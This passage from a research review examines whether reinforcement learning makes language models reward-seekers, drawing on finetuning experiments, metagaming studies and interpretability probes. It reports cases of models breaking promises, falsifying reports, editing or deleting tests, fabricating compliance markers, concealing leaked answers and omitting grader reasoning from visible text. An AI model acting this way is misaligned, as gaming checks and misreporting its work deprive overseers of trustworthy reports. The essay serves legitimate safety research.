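To see what training on reward adds, Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, taken from early to late in a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training. They finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for every combination of three features, six pairs of authorities and two directions of belief, for a total of 144.

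The researchers tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks. Four had been used in the validation. The other ten involved a moral or safety conflict, such as whether to falsify a compliance report, but for this measurement they looked only at the style of the code. They included these tasks because they expected ambiguous situations to make a model think more about what a grader wants.

Averaged over all 14 sets, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training when compared with users, leadership and EU law. The gaps among those three changed comparatively little. The table gives the estimated probability that the gap was larger at the late checkpoint than at the early one.

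| Tasks | Grader against users | Grader against leadership | Grader against EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python tasks | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Broken promises | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Ethical dilemmas | 0.171 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| Agentic coding | 0.658 | 0.806 | 0.598 |
| All 14 sets, averaged | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The gap between grader and users probably shrank on ethical dilemmas, and the evidence for any rise is weak on agentic coding, where the model works through longer programming exercises with tools. Højmark and colleagues don't know why. For the ten added sets, the probability exceeded 0.95 in 20 of 30 comparisons, so the average doesn't depend on a few extreme cases.

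The values of 1.000 overstate how certain the result is. They account for random variation in the programs each copy wrote, but the researchers trained only one copy for each setting, and another training run might have produced a somewhat different copy. In a check on a smaller model, five repeated runs of one setting ended with rates between 82% and 86%. These rates are reassuringly close, although any two of the runs shared more than 80% of their documents. All four checkpoints also come from a single reinforcement learning run.

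The gap is 2 · (g − d), so it would also rise if users, leadership and EU law lost influence over the model. An equal loss for all three would fit the roughly flat gaps between them. But the invented EU regulation about Python style presumably had little influence to lose, so it is more likely that the grader's influence grew.

### Broken promises and false reports

Choosing quotation marks to suit a grader is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the test on honesty. In one task, the model can finish its program only with a file-editing tool that requires administrator rights. To get those rights, it has to promise a supervisor that it will never use the tool. It must then either break the promise or leave the program unfinished.

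One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other learned the reverse. At the early checkpoint, the first copy broke its promise in 40% of about 300 attempts, and the second in 24% of about 300. At the late checkpoint, the first copy broke it in 87% of attempts and the second in 9%. The gap in log-odds grew from about 0.7 to about 4.2.

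The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before training on any of these documents as it did after learning that the grader rewards finishing, so it already behaved as if finishing was what counted. The belief that the grader rewards honesty made a large difference, cutting the rate to 9% even though the same documents said that the leadership wanted the task finished. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate, probably because thousands of pages about honesty made honesty more salient. The contrast between the two copies therefore matters more than either rate alone.

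A fixed habit of breaking promises to finish coding tasks can't explain these results, because a habit wouldn't depend on what the model had recently learned about its grader. Imitation can't explain the growth either, since both checkpoints came from the same pretrained model. But imitation may still affect how the disposition appears, if reward has made the model more likely to play a character who cares about scores.

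In a second task, the model faces some bad consequence unless it falsifies figures in a report to regulators. Beliefs about the grader again made a small difference at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint. Both tasks closely resemble situations in the documents, which described agents that could either get around an obstacle covertly or admit failure, so the results don't establish how far the model would apply such beliefs in situations that look quite different.

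### Models trained to cheat

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two more models to test, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5. It had trained both by reinforcement learning on coding tasks, rewarding any solution that passed the unit tests, and both learned to edit the test files instead of solving the tasks. Højmark and colleagues had no part in this training, so these models were a fairer test of the method than the ones they had built themselves.

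The comparison on short Python tasks measured how much more often each model wrote comprehensions when the grader preferred them than when the rival authority did. For gpt-oss-120b, this difference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points, as mentioned earlier. For Kimi K2.5, the average difference rose only from 2 to 15 points after training to cheat. These figures fit Redwood's independent impression that the training affected gpt-oss-120b more strongly.

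The documents never mentioned editing tests, and using comprehensions is unrelated to it, so the rise suggests a general disposition and not just a learned trick. This is the clearest evidence that reward can strengthen such a disposition, because the researchers could compare each model before and after a known course of reinforcement learning. But the tests that determined the reward were blatantly mismatched to the task, so ordinary training with better graders might have a much smaller effect.

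### Better recall or a stronger preference

Another possible explanation for the rise in o3 is that later checkpoints were better at remembering the documents. When asked directly, copies of every checkpoint could name the grader's preference almost without error, but the later ones mentioned the documents' contents more often while coding. Among the fifth of attempts with the longest reasoning on the ten added sets of tasks, the share that mentioned a preference from the documents rose from about 1% to 11%.

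The near-flat gaps between the other authorities don't rule out this explanation. Suppose a model always cares more about its grader than about users, but recalls either one's preferences only a fraction r of the time. Its gap is then roughly 2r · (g − d), so the gap grows as recall improves, even if what the model cares about stays the same. If two authorities matter equally to the model, the gap between them stays at zero however large r becomes.

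Højmark and colleagues addressed this by counting only attempts in which the model's reasoning recalled at least one preference correctly and none wrongly. The grader's advantage still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 against each rival. This is their most important check, but it uses little data. On each of the ten added sets, the filter removed about 99% or more of the early checkpoint's attempts, and on several it removed all of them. The comparison therefore uses only seven or eight of the 14 sets.

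Whether better recall is a rival explanation is also debatable. The documents contained as much about the other authorities as about the grader, yet the model reasoned almost exclusively about the grader's preferences. If reward training makes a model think of its grader more often and act accordingly, it has made the model more reward-seeking by the researchers' own definition. A general improvement in memory would not by itself meet that definition, and the experiment doesn't fully separate the two effects.

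The rise also remained when the researchers compared attempts with similar lengths of reasoning, and when they used plain differences in rates instead of log-odds. The late checkpoint judged the documents slightly less realistic than the early one did, but by a similar amount for every authority. The researchers have not tested whether a model that is better at programming simply associates code more closely with graders than with users or executives. They suggest testing this by setting the grader against Python's official style guide, an authority at least as closely connected with programming.

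### When the prompt states the conflict

Højmark and colleagues also tested the models without training them on documents, by putting the opposing preferences directly in the prompt. Both o3 checkpoints again favoured the grader, but this time the preference did not grow consistently during training. When the conflict appeared in the parts of the prompt reserved for developers' instructions, the early checkpoint favoured the grader more strongly than the later one did. When it appeared in the user's message, the gap between the grader and users grew from 56 to 69 percentage points, while the gap between the grader and leadership barely changed.

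The researchers trust the document version more because the late checkpoint's response to a stated preference is harder to interpret. That checkpoint reasons more about whether it is being tested and generally follows instructions less reliably. Prompt-based results can also be unstable. In GPT-5.5, adding one line that hinted at a hidden purpose turned gaps of 19 and 40 points in the grader's favour into gaps of 9 and 5 points against it.

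Those are good reasons to distrust the prompt version. But Højmark and colleagues also count it against the prompt version that it failed to show the increase they expected, when the experiment was meant to test whether that increase occurs. The prompt version had passed its own validation, reliably identifying the authority that models had been instructed to please. The better reason to trust the document version over the prompt version is that it detected a change that other researchers had produced in the cheating models.

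### Side effects of changing beliefs

Each measurement is taken on a finetuned copy, but the conclusion is about the original model. If training on documents changes more than the intended belief, the copy's behavior may no longer be good evidence about the original.

There is some evidence of such side effects. The three models with known favourites took the action their favourite wanted in about 70% of cases before training on documents, and in 37% to 46% afterwards. Each still chose its favourite's action about three times as often as either rival's. According to a follow-up by the same researchers, *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, the software they used stored both rounds of training in the same small set of added weights, so the second could partly overwrite the first. After learning the documents, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b edited test files in only 2% of attempts,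 no more often than the ordinary version. But it still cheated, making an impossible test pass 39% of the time, compared with 16% for the ordinary version.

Models sometimes also learn a different belief from the intended one. The follow-up describes an attempt to teach Kimi K2.5 that developers would make it unlearn its abilities if it scored too well on a benchmark, to see whether it would deliberately do badly. It sometimes did badly, but because it thought the unlearning had already happened and it was no longer able to do well. Anyone who looked only at the scores would have mistaken this for deliberate underperformance.

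Comparing two copies removes the side effects they share, but not those that depend on which authority prefers what. Documents about a grader might be more believable or vivid than documents about executives, which could bias the gap at every checkpoint. This is less likely to explain why the gap grows, unless later checkpoints respond more strongly to the difference. Højmark and colleagues have not compared the original and finetuned models on a wide range of unrelated prompts, which would show how large the side effects are.

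Another concern is that models may see through the documents. Automated graders scanned about 80,000 attempts for signs of suspicion. The researchers read the flagged cases and found only one in which the model suspected that the information might be a deliberate distraction. The scan covers only doubts that a model writes down, and a more capable model might notice the inconsistency without mentioning it.

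### What the starting point was

The study includes no purely pretrained model, and even its earliest checkpoint had already had some reinforcement learning. The results therefore support the claim that sensitivity to the grader grew during reward training, but not that it began there. Pretraining text describes exams, graders and AI systems that pursue reward, so a model might have some of this sensitivity before reward training. Testing a pretrained model the same way would show how much, though a model that hasn't learned to follow instructions might need different tasks.

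The effect may also depend on the kind of training. A test of Olmo 3 by vigji found no sign that reward training had made it a reward-seeker. Olmo's training may have given it less reason to think about graders, or the method may have missed the effect. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a null result in a new model could be due to a poor setup.

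Most of the tasks are also short programming exercises, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. Long assignments matter more in practice but are harder to study, because a model working on a difficult task may never recall the documents. A small gap on such a task could mean either that the model's beliefs about its grader don't influence its actions or that it didn't recall the documents.

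### Reward as an end or a means

A model that sides with its grader may seek reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding retraining. Højmark and colleagues call these terminal and instrumental reward-seeking, and their definition covers both. Either kind of model would break its promise if it believed that the grader rewarded finishing.

The difference would matter once the grader could no longer affect the model's other goals. A model that pleases its grader only to protect one of those goals would then have no reason to continue, but one that values approval for its own sake might. According to the follow-up, current reward-seeking is more likely to be terminal, though all the results are consistent with either kind.

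It proposes a further experiment to separate instrumental from terminal reward-seekers. Researchers would change a model's beliefs about whether the grader has any power over the model's long-term goals, but not its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Only an instrumental reward-seeker should then behave differently. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that other motives similar to a desire for reward may be at least as plausible and carry different risks. The current experiment also can't distinguish those motives if they lead the model to do what its grader rewards.

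## Signs of the grader in written reasoning and internal activity

When Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about their graders, the models' behaviour also changed, but the experiment doesn't identify the internal states responsible. The strongest claim about reward training is that an internal state represents the grader and influences what the model writes. Researchers have looked for such a state in the reasoning that models write before they act and, more recently, in the networks' internal activity.

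Dretske's conditions for action and the teleosemantic account of representation suggest three checks for any internal state that might represent the grader. The state should carry information about the grader, the model should use that information when it produces its output, and training should have recruited the state because it carried that information. A state can pass the first check and fail the other two. For example, a network that has just read the word "exam" carries information about exams, even if that information doesn't affect the next line of code it writes.

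### What o3 wrote about its overseers

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) use "metagaming" to describe a model reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario in its prompt. They follow o3 through a capabilities-focused stretch of reinforcement learning that came before any safety training. In tests of whether a model behaves well, the share of attempts in which o3 wrote that it might be taking such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no tasks of that kind. In tests of engineering skill, that share stayed at zero. Metagaming as a whole became more common in both kinds of test.

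Longer reasoning does not fully explain the increase. In one test, the model records measurements above a permitted limit and can falsify the log to avoid a penalty. Reasoning about graders and overseers became steadily more common in this test, while the length of the reasoning hardly changed. The model seems to have become more inclined to think about whether it was being tested, but it did not become significantly better at telling tests from real use when researchers asked it afterwards.

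The model's reasoning about evaluation also depended on what it stood to lose. In another test, the prompt states that the model is being evaluated and that a score above some threshold will stop its developers from deploying it. Reasoning about the evaluation grew over the training run in this version, but not in a version where a score below the threshold had the same consequence. If the model had only learned to mention tests whenever a prompt mentions one, this reasoning would have grown in both versions.

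The model also searched its surroundings more often for a grader it assumed existed. On tests designed to provoke reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that o3 checkpoints looked for or read the grader in up to a third of attempts. In one example, which they chose because it was striking, a user asked for an odd number while a block of metadata revealed a grader that rewarded even ones. The model ignored the user's request and did what the grader rewarded.

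But more reasoning about graders did not always change behaviour. In another test, the model answers a survey in private and then has to give a safety board a copy, which it can falsify. Over the run, it considered a growing range of ideas about what the test might reward, yet it misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start. Either the extra reasoning had little effect on the choice, or its effects in different attempts cancelled out.

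### Guesses about what a grader checks

Anthropic reports similar reasoning in its system cards, the documents a developer publishes about testing a new model. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes early training snapshots that speculated about graders even though the prompts didn't say anyone was grading. In most cases, the model was following unusually detailed instructions on a bare virtual computer with one usable application, and it may have taken these conditions as signs of a training task.

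In one case, the model had to add a post to a business's scheduling tool. It listed what the grader "probably checks", such as whether the post contained a certain web address and no hashtags. This case is ambiguous because the user had asked for the same things, so a model that cared only about the user would have written the same post. A second case is more revealing. The user wanted to schedule a lesson for a date that had already passed, and the model speculated that the grader's clock might be set to an earlier date, whereas a model concerned with the user would have asked what the user meant.

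These cases concerned Anthropic because they implied that the model's behavior at that stage was aimed more at appearing to succeed than at succeeding. Anthropic saw no clear cases of such open reasoning in the finished model, which also behaved better overall than its predecessors.

In one case from the card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model's reasoning does match its act. An early version had instructions not to read database records that held the answer to its task, but an overly broad search accidentally displayed the answer. The model submitted the leaked figure without disclosing this. According to Anthropic, it also widened its reported margin of error, reasoning that the result should look "tight but not implausibly tight". The model was plainly choosing an output for its effect on whoever might check it, but its reasoning fits a suspicious colleague as well as a grader.

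### Why the text is weak evidence

Outcome-based training typically gives credit to every token of a successful attempt, including reasoning that made no difference to the answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) propose judging whether written reasoning deserves trust by its cumulative effect on the final answer and by whether a separate checker can get an unambiguous answer from it. They conclude that rewarding outcomes does not guarantee that reasoning will do well on either measure. A model could therefore write at length about its grader without this affecting what it does.

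It is often hard to tell what o3's reasoning is about. The model used "the evaluation" and "the training environment" interchangeably. As training went on, words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" more often referred to oversight, which Schoen and Nitishinskaya discovered only through extensive reading. The name "Redwood", presumably from Redwood Research, became a label for almost anything to do with evaluation or deception. A search for the word "grader" would have missed much of this. When the model misbehaved, the researchers could not read its reason directly from the text.

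Models also take actions aimed at their graders without writing about them. Højmark and colleagues report that, on the tests designed to provoke reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about graders in 30% to 32% of attempts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. So in at least 7% of attempts, a model took such an action without writing about the grader in its reasoning.

Reasoning about graders may disappear during training for at least two reasons. Between the late o3 checkpoint and the released model, which had further training, the share of attempts with metagaming in the log test fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to keep honest logs for honest reasons, or to satisfy its overseers without mentioning them, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell which. On an impossible coding task, the same further training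 reduced metagaming only from 62.1% to 58.3%.

Training pressure on the written reasoning can produce the second outcome, as it did in Google's accidental experiment with a penalty on shortcuts. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that graders could read the reasoning of recent OpenAI models during some of their training, and that Anthropic has accidentally allowed this too. The reviewer mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of the evidence that its models' reasoning remained useful for monitoring. But a model trained this way had some incentive to leave out whatever a grader might dislike, so if its reasoning doesn't mention a grader, that is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be that the model wasn't considering one.

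### Translating activity into words

Looking inside the network avoids some of these problems. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. One component of a natural language autoencoder translates the activations at one token into a short English description. The description can mention things that appear nowhere in the model's text, so the tool appeals to anyone looking for thoughts about graders that the model didn't write down.

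Anthropic sampled tens of thousands of episodes from across Claude Opus 4.8's reinforcement learning. It picked 50 random tokens from the model's own text in each episode, translated each token's activations into a description, and had a Claude-based classifier decide whether the description reflected reasoning about a grader or a scoring rubric. In about 5% of episodes, the classifier found such reasoning although neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading. Some of it occurred on ordinary lines of code. A second classifier looked for cases in which the model seemed to be adapting its behaviour to game the grader instead of doing the task. It found them in 0.5% of all episodes, including some where the prompt had mentioned grading.

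These figures could easily be too high or too low. Suppose one flagged token is enough to count an episode, and the procedure wrongly flags one token in a thousand. The chance of at least one false alarm among 50 tokens is then 1 − 0.999^50, or 4.9%, which would account for the whole result. But suppose the model's internal activity really does concern the grader on 1% of the tokens in an episode. The chance that a sample of 50 would miss all of them is 0.99^50, or about 61%. Anthropic has some confidence from other early experiments that the translator didn't simply invent the awareness, but doesn't trust the procedure to give precise rates.

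Individual episodes are easier to interpret because we can compare the descriptions with what the model did. Claude Mythos Preview once had to complete a task without using macros, which are small recorded programs. It used them anyway, and at the top of its script it set a variable named "No_macro_used" to true, which the script never used. Anthropic's translator described the variable as a marker meant to signal compliance to possible checkers, and it is hard to think of another purpose.

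In another episode, the same model deleted a test file that its fix had broken and reported success without mentioning the deletion. It wrote nothing about grading, but around 10% of the descriptions of its internal activity concerned a grader, including a worry about a penalty for deleting tests. The model had read in its prompt that most of the reward came from making the failing tests pass, so it is unsurprising that it represented grading. Anthropic did not test whether these representations affected the model's behavior in either episode.

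The translator can also hallucinate, and Anthropic does not treat its descriptions as a reliable account of what the model is thinking, according to the company's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model. A description by itself indicates only that the model associates its situation with a concept, not that it is reasoning about the concept or acting on it. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, points out that the judges come largely from the same family of models as the one under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

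### A direction for being graded

Anthropic therefore checked the translations for Claude Mythos 5 with a simpler tool, a linear probe, which measures how far a network's activations point in a chosen direction. To find a direction for grading, the researchers ran the model on pairs of short prompts. In one pair, one prompt was "The Assistant is writing code:" and the other added that this was a training episode in which a language model would grade the code's style. The researchers recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt and subtracted one set from the other. This cancels out whatever the prompts have in common, so the difference should mostly reflect the added words.

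Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the method. If the plain prompt gives (2, 1, 0) and the grading prompt gives (2, 4, 4), the direction is (0, 3, 4). The researchers then take a token from a real coding episode and subtract the average activation, so that only its distinctive part remains. Suppose this leaves (3, 0, 4). The score is the cosine similarity, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the results and divides by both lengths:

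(0 × 3 + 3 × 0 + 4 × 4) / (5 × 5) = 0.64

A score of 1 would mean the two lists point in the same direction, and a score of 0 would mean they are at right angles. A token that left the list (4, −3, 0) would score −0.36.

Anthropic had sorted its coding environments by how easily a model could exploit a language-model grader. In the translations, awareness of a grader was considerably more common in the high-risk environments, and exploitative awareness occurred almost only there. Probe scores were also higher in the high-risk environments, and within those environments they were higher for episodes whose translations showed awareness of a grader.

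This makes it unlikely that the translator's output is entirely invented, and it is fairly good evidence that the activity carries some information about grading. But the two tools use the same 50 tokens of each episode, so they could both be wrong in the same way. High-risk environments also differ from the others in their prompts and goals. If their prompts contain more demands about style, a direction built from a sentence about grading style could detect those demands rather than the grader. Comparing episodes within the high-risk group reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because prompts vary within that group too.

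Anthropic also tried and failed to measure grader awareness with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features. It suspects the concept is too complex for the features it had. When it measured a related state, awareness of being tested, the results from translations, probes and the model's own ratings were only weakly correlated.

### Weakening the representation

A probe can detect information in a model's activations, but it doesn't show whether the model uses that information. To test whether the model uses a representation, researchers change it and see whether the output changes. In this method, called steering, a program adds a multiple of the representation's direction to the activations, or subtracts one, while the model writes. The rest of the network then computes from the altered values.

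In the small example, subtracting half of (0, 3, 4) from (3, 0, 4) leaves (3, −1.5, 2), which lowers the similarity to the grading direction from 0.64 to about 0.18. If the model's output then changes, something along that direction was influencing it.

Any disturbance might change a network's behaviour, so researchers also steer with control directions unrelated to the question. One comes from the sentences "The train arrived at the station." and "The train left the station." When Anthropic weakened Claude Opus 4.8's awareness of being tested, misbehaviour increased, but it also increased somewhat with the controls. One control damaged the output so badly that Anthropic left it out of part of the analysis.

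Anthropic studied grader awareness in a version of Claude Mythos 5 that differed from the final one in important ways, and kept the steering weak enough that output quality hardly suffered. In the high-risk coding environments, the researchers counted how often the model flagged minor decisions as judgement calls, advertised its own good conduct, and announced that it was following the user's instructions. Weakening the grading direction made these habits less common. It also lowered the reward the model earned for its behaviour, most of all when the direction came from the most specific prompt.

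This is the best evidence so far that a representation of the grader affects what a model does. The effects were modest, though. Steering mainly changed how the model presented its work, and had little effect on the content of its solutions or how it approached them.

It is also unclear what the steering weakened. The most specific prompt described code in "a style that explicitly exploits an LLM judge", so it mentioned a style as well as a judge. Subtracting the direction from that prompt might have made the model less attentive to style, and its announcements rarer, without affecting any representation of a grader. This doubt applies less to the smaller drops in reward with the other prompts, because one of them mentioned only training and grading.

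Steering can also mislead because the same change in behaviour can have different causes. Claude Mythos Preview once searched a computer's memory for passwords it wasn't entitled to, while a feature for unsafe and risky code was active. Anthropic found that weakening the feature stopped this because the model no longer considered searching. Moderately strengthening the feature also suppressed the search, but because the model recognised the action as unsafe and refused. Schoen and Nitishinskaya saw something similar when they steered o3 along a direction that contrasted evaluation with deployment. In some tests, steering either way removed the misbehaviour, which they took as a sign that the contrast didn't match any concept the model was using.

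### Whether reward recruited the state

The grading direction comes from a pair of sentences, one about grading and one not. A pretrained model can already tell such sentences apart, so a similar direction would probably exist in a model that had never received a reward. Finding the direction in a model trained with reinforcement learning is therefore not evidence that reward produced it.

But reward training could still have taught the network to use a concept it first learned for predicting text. If so, the concept should become more active during this training, particularly where it helps earn reward. Anthropic compared snapshots from different points in training and found this pattern in the high-risk environments. Both ordinary and exploitative awareness became more common in the translated activations. A separate monitor looked for written references to guidelines that didn't exist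 in the task, a rough sign that the model had a grader in mind, and these also became more common. The monitor flagged far fewer episodes, but it reads only text, so translation errors can't explain the increase it found.

Højmark and colleagues summarise these results as showing that the distinction between more and less hackable environments grew over training. However, Anthropic measured this growth with the translator and the monitor, the tools whose reliability is most in doubt. It used the probes to confirm the distinction, but not to measure its growth.

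Even a reliable increase in the grading representation could be a side effect of success, just as explanatory comments could become more common because they appeared in code that passed its tests. The steering result is evidence against this explanation, because weakening the grading direction lowered reward. If the representation helps the model earn reward, the policy gradient should strengthen whatever activates it, so we would expect it to grow. Together, the two results are better evidence that training selected the representation for its effect on reward than either is alone.

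Anthropic's steering shows that the representation contributed to reward in the model it steered, but it doesn't show how the representation developed, which is what the claim about recruitment concerns. Ordinary awareness, in which the model merely registers that a grader exists, grew more than the exploitative kind. The model may have become better at recognising training environments and only later begun to use what it recognised. Repeating the steering on snapshots of the model from different points in training would show whether the representation was already contributing to reward while it was growing.

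A comparison with a pretrained model would also help. Anthropic made one for behaviour, but not for signs of the grader. It took episodes in which Claude Mythos Preview had misbehaved, cut them off just before the misbehaviour, and had both the pretrained and the finished model continue them. Training had increased cheating on tasks and exceeding instructions the most, while deception and destructive actions had become slightly less common. The comparison is imperfect because the finished model wrote the openings, and a pretrained model may simply continue their pattern.

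Attempts to trace these changes to particular internal features mostly failed. The same feature often had different effects on behaviour at different stages of training, so an increase in its activity could not explain a change in what the model did. A grader representation that is more active late in training may likewise not be doing what it did earlier. In some cases, Anthropic could trace a behaviour to training data that had reinforced something very similar, for example by searching the data for the same commands. At least some of the misbehaviour therefore looks more like a set of rewarded habits than the result of a general concept of grading.

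### Knowing about a grader and wanting its approval

Most of the grader awareness that Anthropic found appears harmless, because the descriptions mention only that a grader exists. A student can likewise know that an examiner will mark an essay and still write it to get at the truth. A model might even use its idea of the grader as evidence about what the user wants. If the instructions are vague, asking what a fair grader would look for is a sensible way to interpret them. A model that did so would stop relying on the grader once the grader and the user clearly disagreed.

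The three habits in the steering experiment only partly fit this reading. When a model has followed a user's instructions, announcing this doesn't help the user but might impress a judge. But the experiment didn't make pleasing the judge conflict with helping the user, so it can't show which the model would favour. Changing the model's beliefs about its grader does create such a conflict. Researchers could combine the two methods by weakening the grading direction in models that have learned opposite beliefs about their grader. If the representation connects those beliefs to behaviour, the models should then behave more alike.

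Grader awareness appears to be rare in real use. Anthropic found little of it in records of its staff using the model for coding. In samples of OpenAI usage, reviewers confirmed metagaming in only about 0.01% of internal coding conversations and 0.03% of ChatGPT replies. Whatever the reward strengthened seems to become active mainly in situations that resemble training. A model that wanted approval for its own sake might look for graders more widely, although it could have concluded, correctly, that ordinary users don't give rewards.

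Anthropic then rewrote some training prompts to look more like real use, with more natural requests and parts of the software that customers have. The three habits became less common and the model earned less reward, but its awareness of a grader fell only modestly. Something else in the prompts must therefore have caused much of the behaviour. The model may have learned a cued habit of presenting its work in a certain way whenever a task had a certain look, with the representation of the grader adding to the effect.

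Weakening the grading direction caused no striking increase in misbehaviour, so the model's good conduct doesn't appear to depend on representing a grader as present. To test whether this representation encourages cheating, Anthropic suggests strengthening it and looking for more exploitation, but it has not reported such an experiment. The result could be hard to interpret. Strengthening the feature for unsafe code made Claude Mythos Preview refuse, and strengthening the grading direction might likewise improve behaviour if it raised the model's predicted chance of being caught.
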